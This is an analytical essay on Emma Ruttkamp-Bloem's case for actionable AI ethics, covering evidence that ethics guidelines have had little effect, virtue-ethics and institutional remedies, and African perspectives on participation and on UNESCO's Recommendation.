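# Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem on making AI ethics actionable

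## The complaint: many AI ethics principles, little effect

AI ethics guidelines are public documents in which companies, governments and other organisations set out the values, such as fairness, transparency and privacy, that should govern how people build and use artificial intelligence. Most of these guidelines are not binding. Actionable AI ethics is more demanding, because it has to change what people and organisations do. The South African philosopher Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem argued for it in *The quest for actionable AI ethics* (2020), a paper for a Southern African conference on AI research.

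Ruttkamp-Bloem, a professor of philosophy at the University of Pretoria, came to AI ethics from the philosophy of science. The IAEA's 2020 biography *Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem* lists her as leader of the AI ethics group at South Africa's Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research and as a member of COMEST, UNESCO's commission on the ethics of science and technology, for 2020 to 2023. In 2020 she also became chair of the expert group that drafted UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, so she was already leading work on new principles when she published her complaint about the existing ones. The group had 24 specialists, according to Engineering News' *South African professor elected to chair Unesco expert group on AI*. The World Science Forum listed her as COMEST's rapporteur in 2022. By early 2024, when the Munich AI ethics institute TUM IEAI published its interview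 with her, *Reflections on AI*, she was chairing COMEST, heading her department and serving on the UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body.

In *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found 84 documents setting out ethical principles or guidelines for AI, 88% of them released after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. The rest came from universities, professional societies, international bodies and a few others, including one political party. More than a third came from the United States or the United Kingdom. No African or South American country had issued one independently.

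Jobin and colleagues sorted the contents into eleven principles. Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No other principle appeared in half of them. The agreement is weaker than these counts suggest. Issuers who called for transparency wanted anything from the release of source code to the disclosure of investments in AI. Data protection offices and non-profits mostly proposed audits to achieve it, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions. A Council of Europe report (2020) covering 116 documents reached much the same conclusion, finding general agreement on generic principles but sharp disagreement over what to do in practice.

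Ruttkamp-Bloem's complaint starts from this abundance. As an argument it is short:

1. Organisations have published a great many AI ethics guidelines.
2. On the whole, these guidelines seem to have no significant impact on AI practices.
3. So the aim behind them, trustworthy AI, is in danger of becoming "nothing more than a nice ideal".

The hedges in the second line ("on the whole", "seem") are Ruttkamp-Bloem's. Without them, the line would claim that guidelines have no impact, and a single effective guideline would refute it. The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that guidelines are a main route to trustworthy AI. If legislation or better engineering would get there anyway, ineffective guidelines would do little harm beyond the wasted effort. Ruttkamp-Bloem does think guidelines are worth keeping, and she proposes making them actionable on the basis of virtue ethics.

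Carly Kind shared her impatience. In *The term ethical AI is finally starting to mean something*, published in VentureBeat in August 2020, Kind described a first wave of ethical AI "defined by principles and dominated by philosophers" and welcomed a newer wave concerned with power and justice.

### Why a guideline might change nothing

It is easy to run together several different reasons for failure here, and they call for different repairs.

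One explanation is that the principles are too abstract to settle a choice. Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, recalls the dispute over COMPAS, a program that US courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its maker, Northpointe, judged it by calibration, meaning whether a given score indicates the same level of risk for Black and white defendants, and found no problem. The news organisation ProPublica judged it by predictive equality, meaning whether the program wrongly flags the same share of people in each group who do not go on to reoffend, and called it discriminatory. Both sides could have accepted a guideline in favour of fairness without any change to the program. Morley, Kinsey and colleagues (2021), in *Operationalising AI ethics*, likewise attribute much of the trouble to theory that remains too abstract for the people who design the systems.

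Even if a guideline specified which measure of fairness to use, a developer who ignored it would still lose nothing in most places. The two big professional associations in computing, the ACM and the IEEE, can expel a member who breaks their codes. But Mittelstadt (2019) points out in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that software engineers rarely need a licence, so an expelled member can carry on working.

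Another explanation is ethics washing. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), a study of ethics staff in companies, quotes a definition from 2019: "fabricating or exaggerating a company's interest in equitable AI systems that work for everyone". On this account, the guideline has worked for the company that issued it. It has improved the company's reputation and perhaps delayed regulation, since (as Mittelstadt notes) public commitments to self-regulation give policymakers a reason not to pursue new rules. More detailed wording wouldn't help, because nobody meant the guideline to guide anyone.

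Ruttkamp-Bloem took up this suspicion later in *The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2023), a set of lecture slides. A page headed "Downsides of Self-Regulation" lists human rights violations first, with "ethics blue-washing" in brackets, followed by privacy, diversity, inclusion, bias and data ownership. She does not define "ethics blue-washing" on the slides, but presumably it means roughly the same as ethics washing. She gives no cases there either, so the page is better evidence of what she believes than of how often it happens. The pages that follow, on the lack of a global standard and the continuing need for global regulation, make her view fairly clear. She also asks that actionable guidance be concrete enough to make an impact, firm enough to ensure adherence and flexible enough to remain valid in future. The first two requirements address the first two problems above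 rather directly.

### What medicine has and AI development lacks

Mittelstadt, of the Oxford Internet Institute, gives the most developed explanation of the failure. Many AI guidelines converge on principles that closely resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics, and principles do seem to have shaped conduct in medicine. Mittelstadt argues that they could do so because of four supporting conditions, all of which AI development lacks.

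Doctors share an aim, the health of the patient, and owe patients fiduciary duties, which require them to put the patient's interests first. Developers in private companies have no equivalent of the patient. They and their employers owe their principal duties to shareholders, so public and private interests compete. Doctors have also learned from their profession's long history, often after atrocities. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi human experiments, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the abuses of the Tuskegee syphilis study. People who build AI come from many disciplines and have no comparable shared account of what makes a good practitioner.

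The other two gaps are more practical. Medicine has tested ways of turning principles into decisions, including ethics committees, licensing schemes and detailed codes. As a result, clinicians seldom cite the high-level principles and work from institutional policies and precedents instead. In AI, researchers have mostly tried such methods in universities, where they don't have to release a product. Medicine also has sanctions for negligence. A doctor can face a malpractice claim or lose the licence to practise.

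Hospitals and drug companies face commercial pressure too, but Mittelstadt argues that they work under strict regulation designed to keep profit from overriding patients' interests, whereas in 2019 AI had no comparable unified framework. The EU has since adopted its AI Act, which has narrowed part of this gap, at least in Europe. If Mittelstadt is right, the success of principles in medicine is not evidence that they will succeed in AI. His argument doesn't show that they have failed in AI, which would require evidence about what people do.

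### Does a code change decisions?

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, ran the most direct test. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. They told about half of the participants, chosen at random, that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the others that it was the ACM code, and had them read a short version with the option to open the full text. Everyone then considered eleven short dilemmas, based largely on real ones, about such things as collecting user data or reporting a problem. For each dilemma, they chose one of two actions or "unsure".

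The code made no statistically significant difference on any of the eleven, for students or professionals. Excluding the few students who had barely looked at the code did not change this result.

This is a good experiment, but it is often read as showing more than it does. The control group had also heard that ethics was the backbone of the company, so McNamara and colleagues tested the text of a code against a general exhortation rather than against no mention of ethics. They measured what people said they would do after one reading. The groups were also small. On one intellectual property dilemma, 35 of the 49 professionals with the code chose the same option, against 28 of the 56 without it. This gap of 21 percentage points was not significant after McNamara and colleagues corrected for running many tests. A sample this small could have missed a useful effect. They warn that more participants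 might yield significant results, and they list several earlier studies from other fields in which people with a code made fewer unethical choices, alongside others that found no effect.

Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis that may reconcile these results. Across studies of professional behaviour, simply having a code had no discernible effect on unethical conduct, but codes did have an effect where organisations had embedded them in their culture and actively enforced them. If that is right, the second premise of the complaint holds for guidelines as most organisations have used them, but guidelines might do more under better conditions.

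Recent evidence supports this complaint. In September 2026 the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* described interviews with engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. The engineers could readily name the risks in their systems, and many could describe the safeguard they wanted, but they lacked the authority and the incentive to add it. Alessia Vlasceanu, who led the study, concludes that training individual engineers harder will not solve the problem, which is a difficulty for proposals to fix AI ethics through character. The interviews don't show how common the situation is, and the researchers plan a larger survey. Blasco-Arcas and Lee (2026) report in *Sceptical by design* that 75% of organisations have adopted policies on the use of AI, but fewer than half monitor their systems for accuracy or misuse.

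One new finding does not fit neatly with this complaint. Developers now use configuration files, which are mostly plain-language instructions, to steer AI coding agents (programs that write and change software with some independence). *Ethics by Configuration* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) examined 40,079 such files from 8,893 public software projects and found statements matching an ethical principle in 39.4% of the files and 61.5% of the projects. These statements put principles in a form that somebody might act on. For instance, accountability becomes a rule that the agent must get a human's approval.

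But Gao and colleagues looked for instructions whose content corresponds to Australia's national AI principles, which doesn't show that the principles influenced the developers who wrote them. They acknowledge that some of the instructions may just be good engineering practice. A developer can want to approve changes before an agent makes them without ever having heard of the Australian principles. The instructions mostly concern developers and maintainers, and only rarely society or the environment, which the published frameworks were supposed to protect. Whether the agents obey the instructions is untested.

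### A guideline that reached the law

The best counterexample to the complaint is the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which an expert group appointed by the European Commission published in 2019. The guidelines set out seven key requirements. *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Stix 2021) reports that the Commission based its planned legal obligations for "high-risk" AI systems on these requirements, in the early proposal that led to the EU AI Act. Stix wrote before the Act was final, so this shows influence on the plan, not on every clause that legislators eventually passed.

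Stix credits the way the group worked. It drew on many sectors and took public comments on a draft, and after publication the Commission tested the accompanying checklist in fifty day-long interviews with companies. Critics still complained of industry influence. Stix concedes that clear cases like this are "few and far between", but notes that most guidelines were then under two years old, so it may have been too early to judge them. The same caution applies to Ruttkamp-Bloem's premise, which dates from 2020.

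The example is consistent with her claim, which she qualified with "on the whole," but it shows that a guideline can take effect without persuading developers. Officials took up the seven requirements and began turning them into duties.

Ratti, a philosopher at the University of Bristol, would say that this is what principles are for. He distinguishes "ethics and AI", which evaluates the tasks and goals of AI systems against society's existing norms, from "ethics in AI", which builds norms into their design. A third kind, "ethics of AI", concerns how systems and human practices shape each other. Lists of principles mostly belong to ethics and AI. Ratti argues that critics who call them useless because engineers can't implement them are expecting them to do the job of ethics in AI. Unlike a rule, which tells you what to do, a principle has to be weighed against other principles. Like a constitution,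 it gives a general orientation and leaves particular communities to work out the standards.

This seems right as a reply to the charge of abstraction. It is a weaker reply to the criticism about enforcement, which Ratti also calls misplaced but never separately answers. The comparison with constitutions also counts against Ratti's argument, because constitutions usually come with legislatures and courts that turn general clauses into particular rulings and can make people comply. Ratti leaves the equivalent work to the communities that build and use AI, and Ruttkamp-Bloem complains that they mostly haven't done it.

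## The 2020 remedy: trained habits, shared research and AI ethics capital

If principles only give a general orientation, someone still has to work out what they require in a particular case and then do it. Ruttkamp-Bloem's remedy is largely about who does this and how they become good at it. She argues that AI ethics should become a multi-disciplinary field focused on concrete research, and that it should work as a dynamic system based on virtue ethics. Both changes are meant to get all AI actors to take responsibility for their own actions and hold others accountable for theirs. UNESCO uses "AI actor" for any person or organisation involved in at least one stage of a system's life, including end users and universities as well as programmers.

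### Research and habit

A word like "fairness" illustrates the case for working across disciplines. Stix cites Xiang and Raji (2019), who found that technical researchers borrow legal terms about fairness, often without understanding the law behind them, and that lawyers make the reverse mistake. Both groups can sign the same guideline and discover that they disagree only when someone has to build something. Research inside organisations might expose such disagreements sooner. *Managing AI ethics tensions* (Velayudan, 2023), a master's dissertation that Ruttkamp-Bloem supervised, is a small example of such research. It is a case study of the South African pay-television company MultiChoice.

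A call for multi-disciplinary work still leaves open whom to invite. Ratti argues that different kinds of AI ethics need different expertise. Whether courts should use risk scores at all is presumably a question for lawyers and political philosophers, but choosing between two measures of error also requires a statistician.

Virtue ethics starts from good character rather than from rules or consequences. Aristotle compared virtues to crafts, because people become just by doing just things, much as builders learn by building. With enough practice, a person develops a settled disposition to notice what matters in a situation and act on it. Aristotle called the judgement involved *phronesis*, or practical wisdom. It is supposed to work where no rule applies, which is why it suits a dynamic system. For example, a developer who habitually asks who might get hurt can ask that about today's coding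 agents, which a committee writing rules in 2020 could hardly have foreseen.

Still, changing technology is not in itself a reason to rest ethics on virtue. A committee could revise its principles every year, and the result would be dynamic without any virtue in it. Virtue adds a motive, as Ryan Khurana argued in an op-ed in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*. Khurana describes two ways in which principles fail. In non-adoption, organisations ignore them. In recuperation, organisations adopt the language without the content, so that internal memos make talk of responsibility normal while few people understand it. Better-written principles would not obviously help with either problem, and Khurana proposes cultivating virtuous technologists and managers.

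Hagendorff had already argued in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) that virtue ethics should augment rule-based AI ethics. He worried especially about the diffusion of responsibility, where everyone on a large project assumes that the problem belongs to someone else. He thought that only virtue ethics practised collectively, across whole communities of tech professionals, could get around this. In *Understanding responsibility in Responsible AI* (2021), Constantinescu, Voinea and colleagues link virtue and responsibility more closely, arguing that context and the "dianoetic" virtues (Aristotle's virtues of intellect, including practical wisdom) help to ground moral responsibility itself. If that is right, telling people to take responsibility achieves little when they have never learned to judge the situation they are in.

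Holding others accountable, by contrast, takes at least two parties. Ruttkamp-Bloem places universities, civil society, policymakers and private companies on a single continuum because their interests in AI ethics are connected. Universities train the engineers whom companies hire, and campaigners find the harms that legislators then regulate. This account of interdependence is plausible but rather optimistic. A bank and a person denied a loan by its software are both on the continuum, but only the bank can inspect the software.

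### AI ethics capital

Ruttkamp-Bloem calls the outcome of actionable AI ethics "AI ethics capital" and considers it essential if trustworthy AI is to last. She defines a country's AI ethics capital as the up-to-date, multi-disciplinary knowledge, skills and competencies of its individual AI actors. These competencies drive the actors' ethical habits and inform the country's AI ethics guidelines. The guidelines then help to create personal, social and economic wellbeing, because people can live harmoniously and ethically with the resulting technology. These guidelines would presumably have more effect than the ones criticised earlier, because competent people with good habits would both write and receive them.

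Momčilović's related idea of "national AI capital" refers to a country's capacity to develop and apply AI systems and cope with their challenges, with the aim of increasing wellbeing and competitiveness. A government with excellent engineers and a very efficient surveillance system might have plenty of national AI capital but hardly any AI ethics capital.

The weakest step in Ruttkamp-Bloem's account is the claim that competencies drive habits. Aristotle held the reverse, that competence grows out of practice. Wilders, Martínez de Rituerto de Troya and Dobbe (2025), in *The Socratic Dialogue as a Method for Virtue Ethics in AI*, also cite studies in which professional ethicists behaved no more ethically than other people, which suggests that knowledge alone is not enough. The claim holds if "competencies" is read charitably to include practised moral skill, but then habits also build the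 competencies that drive them. That is a reasonable account of how people learn, though it makes AI ethics capital hard to measure separately from its effects.

*Competence requirements for AI ethicists professionals*, from the German standards body DIN, offers one starting point for measuring AI ethics capital. It sorts what an AI ethicist needs into knowledge, skills and attitudes. An examiner could test the knowledge and a sample of the skills, but attitudes are easier to fake, and habits show up only in conduct. The document also covers a single occupation, whereas AI ethics capital belongs to everyone from researchers to end users.

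Records of conduct would probably be better evidence than certificates. A country could survey how often staff raise concerns about an AI system, how often a concern changes the product, and whether the people who raised it still work at the company a year later. Companies could manipulate these figures too, but the figures would at least show whether anyone uses the competence. Under Ruttkamp-Bloem's definition, the knowledge of the engineers in the University of Manchester interviews counts towards the national stock of AI ethics capital, even though they lacked the authority to act on it.

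### An invented example: fair credit scores

Suppose a lender asks a developer, Lerato, to build a credit-scoring model and tells her to make it fair. She tests it on the lender's records of 2,000 past loans, 1,000 from the north of a city and 1,000 from the south. In the north 800 borrowers repaid, and in the south 500 did. The model would have approved 800 northerners, of whom 720 repaid, and 400 southerners, of whom 360 repaid. An approval therefore means the same thing in both places, because 90% of approved borrowers repaid. But the model would have turned away 80 of the 800 northerners who repaid, or 10%, and 140 of the 500 southerners who did, or 28%.

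Lerato can't work out from the principle of fairness which of these figures ought to match, but she can see from it that there is something to settle, and she can raise it using a word her colleagues already accept. The checklist helps her more, because she compared the two districts in response to an item on it. Checklists are also useful when people are tired. But once Lerato has entered both numbers, she has finished the checklist, even if she hasn't settled which figures ought to match.

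No item requires her to find out why so many southerners default, but the figure bothers her, and her training leads her to call the southern branch. She learns that many customers there do seasonal work, and that the lender records any payment more than a month late as a default. Many of the customers recorded as defaulting paid in full. The model has been trained on a bad definition of default, and choosing between fairness measures would not have fixed that.

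Correcting the records will take three weeks. Lerato's manager wants the model live on Friday.

The principle fails to prevent the launch because the manager can truthfully say that approvals are equally reliable in both districts. The checklist doesn't prevent it either, since every item is complete. Lerato's habits lead her to object, perhaps very well, but the model still goes live on Friday. A manager with the same habits might have waited. A reviewer with the power to block the launch could also have stopped it, and a law that made wrongful refusals expensive might have too, and neither requires the manager to be a good person.

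### What counts as "actionable"

People who call for actionable AI ethics often disagree about who should act. Stix assigns the job to governments. She wants principles that officials can turn into policy, and she proposes a procedure for the people who draft them. They should start with a "landscape assessment" of the technology, the public's understanding of it and the existing law. They should then consult outsiders before, during and after drafting, and supply tools for putting the principles into effect. She cites as a cautionary example a task force that New York City created to review its use of automated decisions. Critics attributed its weak recommendations partly to a lack of resources for finding out what the city was doing. Stix's procedure would not have helped Lerato directly, but it might have produced the law she needed.

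In *Ethics as a Service*, which focuses on companies, Morley, Elhalal and colleagues (2021) argue that almost all existing tools for applying principles are either too flexible, so developers can pick whichever interpretation suits them, or too strict to allow for context. Many tools also diagnose a problem without providing a way to solve it, and developers tend to treat them as a one-off test.

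Morley and colleagues borrow their solution from cloud computing, where a customer can rent finished software, bare infrastructure, or a platform on which to build its own programs. Ethics as a Service resembles the platform. An independent, multi-disciplinary board would develop an ethical code with the people affected by the company's systems, set a process, and audit the company's whole behaviour. Employees would interpret the code for their own product, choose the tools and justify their decisions in public. Digital Catapult was piloting part of this in 2021, and Morley and colleagues say they don't yet know whether it works. They also leave open who decides to stop development when a system turns out to be harmful, which is the central question in Lerato's case.

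Hagendorff puts the burden on practitioners. According to Wilders and colleagues, his later framework has four basic virtues, each matching a familiar principle: justice with fairness, honesty with transparency, responsibility with accountability, and care with safety. The match is so close that these virtues may do little more than rename the principles. His two further virtues, practical wisdom and fortitude, are more interesting because they are meant to help people overcome their own biases and resist pressure from bosses, colleagues and budgets, which lists of principles don't address.

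Herzog and Blank (2024), in *A systemic perspective on bridging the principles-to-practice gap*, criticise people who demand clearly actionable rules, or guidance from outside ethics experts, in order to speed up adoption or create trust. Ethics then risks becoming just another technical requirement. They want inclusive, philosophically grounded reflection, organised through shared platforms. Jonathan Hankins, who reviewed the article for the Bassetti Foundation, reports that they call the attitudes they reject an expression of "ethics as a service".

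Ruttkamp-Bloem disagrees with Morley and colleagues less than this phrase suggests. They also reject complete outsourcing and describe ethics as a reflective process. But they add an auditor, and they seem right to do so, because although collaborative reflection may well improve a product, an outsider cannot tell whether it took place.

Despite the word "actionable", Ruttkamp-Bloem is fairly close to Herzog and Blank in wanting people who can judge for themselves rather than a set of ready-made rules. The word "capital" works against this aim, since it may encourage ministries to treat ethics as an input to economic growth.

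### Can character withstand incentives and power?

The main objection to this remedy is that the problem lies outside anyone's character. Ruster, in *Responsible AI Practices* (2025), reviews the literature and identifies four common barriers to responsible AI: the perceived neutrality of the technology, the power to act, the habit of dividing work into modules as in a supply chain, and organisational culture. An individual developer controls very little of this. Wang and Blok (2025), in *Why putting artificial intelligence ethics into practice is not enough*, add that the practical turn in AI ethics can concentrate on single products and neglect deeper structural problems. Mühlhoff (2025), in *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI*, accuses ethics of "fetishising" the individual moral agent and argues that most AI depends on the shared behaviour of everyone who uses digital media.

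Psychologists have a version of this objection too. In a 1973 experiment, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students to another building and had them pass a man slumped in a doorway. Students who believed they were late were much less likely to stop and help. A launch date can presumably have the same effect on software developers.

Hiring people for their ethical skill doesn't remove the pressure. Hankins also reviews Dafna Burema's account of working as an in-house AI ethicist, where she had conflicts of interest because she was a colleague, researcher and evaluator at once.

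The best reply is that Ruttkamp-Bloem's proposal covers managers, officials and companies as well as developers, and she asks all of these AI actors to hold one another accountable. Reforming incentives also depends on people who will draft laws, report breaches and investigate them. A country without people disposed to do these things will have good rules that nobody enforces. Aristotle thought that lawmakers make citizens good by forming their habits, so virtue ethics has never been only about individuals.

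This reply succeeds, but it makes good institutions part of how people acquire and exercise virtue, so character can no longer be the remedy for bad institutions. It is also unclear what it means for a company, which UNESCO counts as an AI actor, to have a virtue. The most sensible answer may be that a company's habits are its procedures, which determine who sees the test results, who can delay a launch and what happens to the person who asked for the delay. If so, much of the training the remedy requires is organisational design.

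### A Socratic dialogue at a bank

Wilders and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, studied Socratic dialogue as one way of cultivating virtue among people who work with AI. In a Socratic dialogue, a group holds a structured discussion of a moral problem that one participant has faced. Seven employees of a bank in the Netherlands volunteered: four data scientists, two legal specialists and a compliance and ethics expert. All had worked on or with the bank's AI systems for monitoring transactions. A professional facilitator led a single session of about two and a half hours on how far "we want a machine to track down crime".

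Each participant offered an experience, and the group voted to examine one from a legal specialist. A customer with an Arabic surname had phoned about a frozen account. The customer had donated to an Islamic foundation, and the bank's system had flagged the transactions. The procedure required the specialist to enter certain codes, say that the freeze was terrorism-related and transfer the call to the fraud and anti-terrorism department. The specialist found the customer's explanation plausible and consulted a manager, but the instruction did not change. The specialist learned only later that the customer had done nothing wrong.

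The others first questioned the specialist about what had happened, and the facilitator stopped them when they began to judge. They then had to say what they would have felt, thought and done at that moment. Their answers differed a good deal. One data scientist sympathised with the customer but thought the investigation justified, and wouldn't have felt so bad about it. Another would have lost confidence in the system and wanted to know how often it went wrong. Wilders and colleagues drew conflicting maxims from the discussion, for example that empathy is important in assessing criminality and that it should be kept to a minimum. They conclude that the participants gained a more refined understanding of justice, care, honesty and responsibility, and that the dialogue fostered practical wisdom and fortitude.

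The first part of this conclusion is believable, but the second goes beyond the evidence. Wilders and colleagues took no measurements before or after the session, had no comparison group and did not follow anyone back to work, so they can't show that a disposition changed. Virtues are supposed to develop through repetition, and this session lasted one afternoon. The participants never named the virtues; the researchers identified them afterwards in the minutes. The session was not audio-recorded, to avoid inhibiting people, and the bank reviewed the material for confidentiality. Wilders and colleagues acknowledge that the case serves mainly to illustrate the method, and they disclose that the first author belonged to a Socratic dialogue group as a hobby.

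They discuss four practical limits: the time a session takes, the need for a skilled facilitator, people's resistance to ethical questioning, and differences in power that keep junior staff quiet. To address the last, they suggest leaving senior managers out of early sessions. That may well help people speak freely, but it also keeps out those who could change the procedure. In the story from the bank, the legal specialist already had the moral perception that the dialogue is meant to develop, and even the courage to query the instruction, but had no way to act on what they saw.

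### When technology shapes the moral agent

The bank's software left no room for discretion or explanation, so it helped determine what a decent employee could do. Ruttkamp-Bloem took up this kind of influence in *Re-imagining Current AI Ethics Policy Debates*, a paper for the next Southern African AI research conference, in 2021. She argues that the vocabulary of AI ethics is still deeply "Cartesian". Descartes separated the thinking mind from the world of things. Most AI policy similarly seems to assume that a fully formed human agent exists separately from technology, and focuses on how the agent should control it.

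Her argument against this picture begins with the philosopher Andy Clark, who holds that the mind extends beyond the skull, so that a notebook someone relies on constantly can be part of how that person remembers. She then turns to Peter-Paul Verbeek and Olya Kudina, whose "mediation theory" gives technology a more active role in shaping people and their social world. Verbeek's best-known example is the ultrasound scan, which presents the fetus as a possible patient and so gives expectant parents decisions that earlier parents never faced. Ruttkamp-Bloem draws on these ideas to develop the concept of "extended moral agency", which she uses to define "moral affordance" as a basis for AI ethics and policy.

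An affordance, in the psychologist James Gibson's sense, is what an environment offers a creature. A chair, for example, offers a place to sit. A moral affordance is then presumably what a technology offers or denies people as moral agents. The bank's procedure gave the employee a way to obey. A button that paused the transfer and sent the case to a human reviewer would have given the same employee, with the same character, a better option that they would have had a use for. This fits Ruttkamp-Bloem's 2024 remark to TUM IEAI that AI was always meant to "augment what it means to be human".

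The idea strengthens the 2020 remedy at its weakest point by making system design part of moral training. But if a person's moral agency extends into the software, the employee who transfers the call can blame the screen, even though the remedy aimed for every actor to take responsibility. Ruttkamp-Bloem could answer that the screen has designers and the procedure has a manager who upheld it. They are also AI actors, so extending agency makes more people answerable for the call without excusing the employee who transferred it.

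## Culture and participation as conditions of action

UNESCO counts end users as AI actors, so Ruttkamp-Bloem's remedy asks a great many people to live by guidelines that they had no part in writing. In a 2023 chapter on responsible AI in Africa, she argues that this helps to explain why guidelines have so little effect. Her argument is roughly this:

1. People are more likely to follow a rule if they helped to shape it and recognise the terms it uses.
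2. The institutions that write AI ethics guidelines have largely left Africans out.
3. So Africans are less likely to follow those guidelines, and their exclusion is also unjust.

The charge of injustice would stand even if the prediction about behaviour were wrong, because Africans who fully obeyed imported rules could still object that nobody had consulted them about those rules.

There is good evidence of the exclusion. *Ethics of AI in Africa* (Yilma, 2025) reports that surveys conducted after that of Jobin and colleagues still found no guidelines from African actors. The preamble to UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020) acknowledged that Africa and several other regions were underrepresented in the debate. In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI counted 118 countries outside the major international AI governance initiatives. Many of them are in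 Africa, according to Research ICT Africa's *Beyond fairness*.

Ruttkamp-Bloem gives much less support for the claim about behaviour, though research on ordinary law supports it a little. Tom Tyler's interviews with Chicago residents, in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), suggest that people comply more readily with authorities whose procedures they consider fair, and that having a say is part of what they mean by fair. A nurse in Lusaka or a ministry in Accra might well follow a rule more willingly after helping to write it. But the willingness of an American company that trains a model on African data to obey the rule presumably doesn't depend on whether Africans find it familiar.

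### Epistemic injustice

Ruttkamp-Bloem describes the exclusion as epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wronging people as knowers. Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker too little credibility. Fricker's example is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury will not believe a Black defendant. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people lack the concepts to make sense of their own experience because their group has had little part in creating shared concepts. Until the mid-1970s, for example, women had no term for sexual harassment, so they struggled to explain what their employers were doing to them.

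Both could happen in AI ethics. A conference panel might discount a Kenyan researcher's report that a speech system fails on local accents. A village might object to a company's map of the villagers' family relationships, but find that the vocabulary of individual privacy doesn't capture the objection.

Ruttkamp-Bloem thinks Africa's exclusion involves both testimonial and hermeneutical injustice. Yilma replies that shutting out African academics because of who they are is testimonial injustice. The classification has some practical importance because organisers can invite people and believe them fairly quickly, while developing new concepts takes longer. Ruttkamp-Bloem's proposals, such as easier travel and more African speakers at global forums, mostly address credibility and access. But people who attend these forums bring their concepts with them, so she is probably right not to separate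 the two forms too sharply.

She connects them with two kinds of harm that the researcher Kate Crawford distinguished in 2017. An AI system does representational harm when it reinforces a group's subordination, for example by showing only white men in search results for "doctor". It does allocation harm when it withholds an opportunity or resource, such as a loan.

Ruttkamp-Bloem suggests that testimonial injustice and representational harm reinforce each other, and that hermeneutical injustice and allocation harm do too. She doesn't spell out every step, but presumably prejudice keeps African researchers off the teams that build AI systems, the systems then portray Africans badly because nobody on the team notices, and the portrayals deepen the prejudice. Likewise, people who can't describe what is unfair about an admissions system can't easily contest it, so they lose places at good schools,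 where they might have learned the concepts they needed.

These loops are a conjecture. Ruttkamp-Bloem offers no data for them and writes only that an analysis of social systems "may very well show" that they exist. Each step is plausible, but a loop continues only if every step is strong enough. Researchers could test part of the conjecture by checking whether teams with African members build systems that misrepresent Africans less, and whether people who use the worse systems then give African speakers less credit.

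### Ethics dumping

Africans do a good deal of the AI industry's work but have had little part in the debate on AI ethics. The European Commission introduced the term "ethics dumping" for the export of unethical research practices to countries with weaker oversight. Luciano Floridi applied it to AI in 2019, and Ruttkamp-Bloem uses it to describe technology companies moving core operations to countries with weak AI regulation.

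She gave examples in Rathenau Instituut's *Trustworthiness of AI is mainly a socio-technical concept*, an interview from when UNESCO was drafting its Recommendation. She said that self-driving car companies, which she didn't name, pay people in West Africa almost nothing to label traffic data in sweatshop-like conditions, for a technology these workers will never have access to. She also described a digital doctor app that arrived in Tanzania with data entirely from the Global North and took almost two years to become useful.

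The app supports the case for participation, because Tanzanian doctors could have pointed out the problem before the launch. A labour inspector would probably help the data labellers more than a role in drafting a code of ethics would, because an employer can exploit people under such a code even if they recognise every word of it.

### Rights and duties

Ruttkamp-Bloem turns to African debates about what a person is to show what more familiar terms might look like. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye argued that people are born into relationships that partly make them who they are, and denied that individuals exist first and then choose to form communities. His "moderate communitarianism" gives the individual and the community equal moral standing. Individuals have rights, but they also have responsibilities for other people's wellbeing, and nobody may exercise a right in a way that compromises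 values such as peace and solidarity. For Gyekye, the common good consists of things that all human beings need, such as dignity, and is not the sum of individual preferences.

Gyekye takes a middle position. Claude Ake held that African moral thought has only communal duties and no individual rights, while Motsamai Molefe accepts rights but gives duties priority. Ruttkamp-Bloem worries that a guideline may sound foreign if its drafters treat rights as the possessions of separate individuals. She says she is not questioning whether Africans respect human rights or whether they should.

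Thinking in terms of duties rather than individual rights could change how developers handle privacy. A developer who thinks in terms of individual rights asks each person for consent before using their genetic data, but those data also reveal a lot about relatives who haven't consented. A developer who thinks in terms of duties would ask what they owe to everyone the data describe. In *The ethics of artificial intelligence, UNESCO and the African Ubuntu perspective*, Van Norren (2022) draws on Ubuntu, the southern African idea that a person is a person through other people. She concludes that individuals should be more open with members of their own group, and that the privacy of the group as a whole deserves stronger protection.

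### What happened to "Living in harmony"

Ruttkamp-Bloem's main example comes from the UNESCO Recommendation. The experts wanted one of its values to draw on Ubuntu and on Eastern philosophies such as Buddhism and Taoism, as concrete proof that the document was global. They called this value "Living in harmony" in the May 2020 draft and based it on the idea that people are all parts of a greater whole, "which is diminished when others are diminished in any way". The wording is very close to Archbishop Desmond Tutu's well-known description of Ubuntu.

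By September, the value had become "Living in harmony and peace" in UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The experts had added an "uncalculated bond of solidarity" and a tendency towards consensus. After member states negotiated the text, the value became "Living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies" in the version UNESCO adopted in 2021.

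Ruttkamp-Bloem calls the result a solid compromise, but regrets that "a fair measure of cultural content" was lost in translation. She thinks the original value went beyond inclusion, diversity and respect for human rights, and that even "solidarity" doesn't quite express it. She explained the value to the Rathenau Instituut by saying that a person who denies another human being's dignity denies their own.

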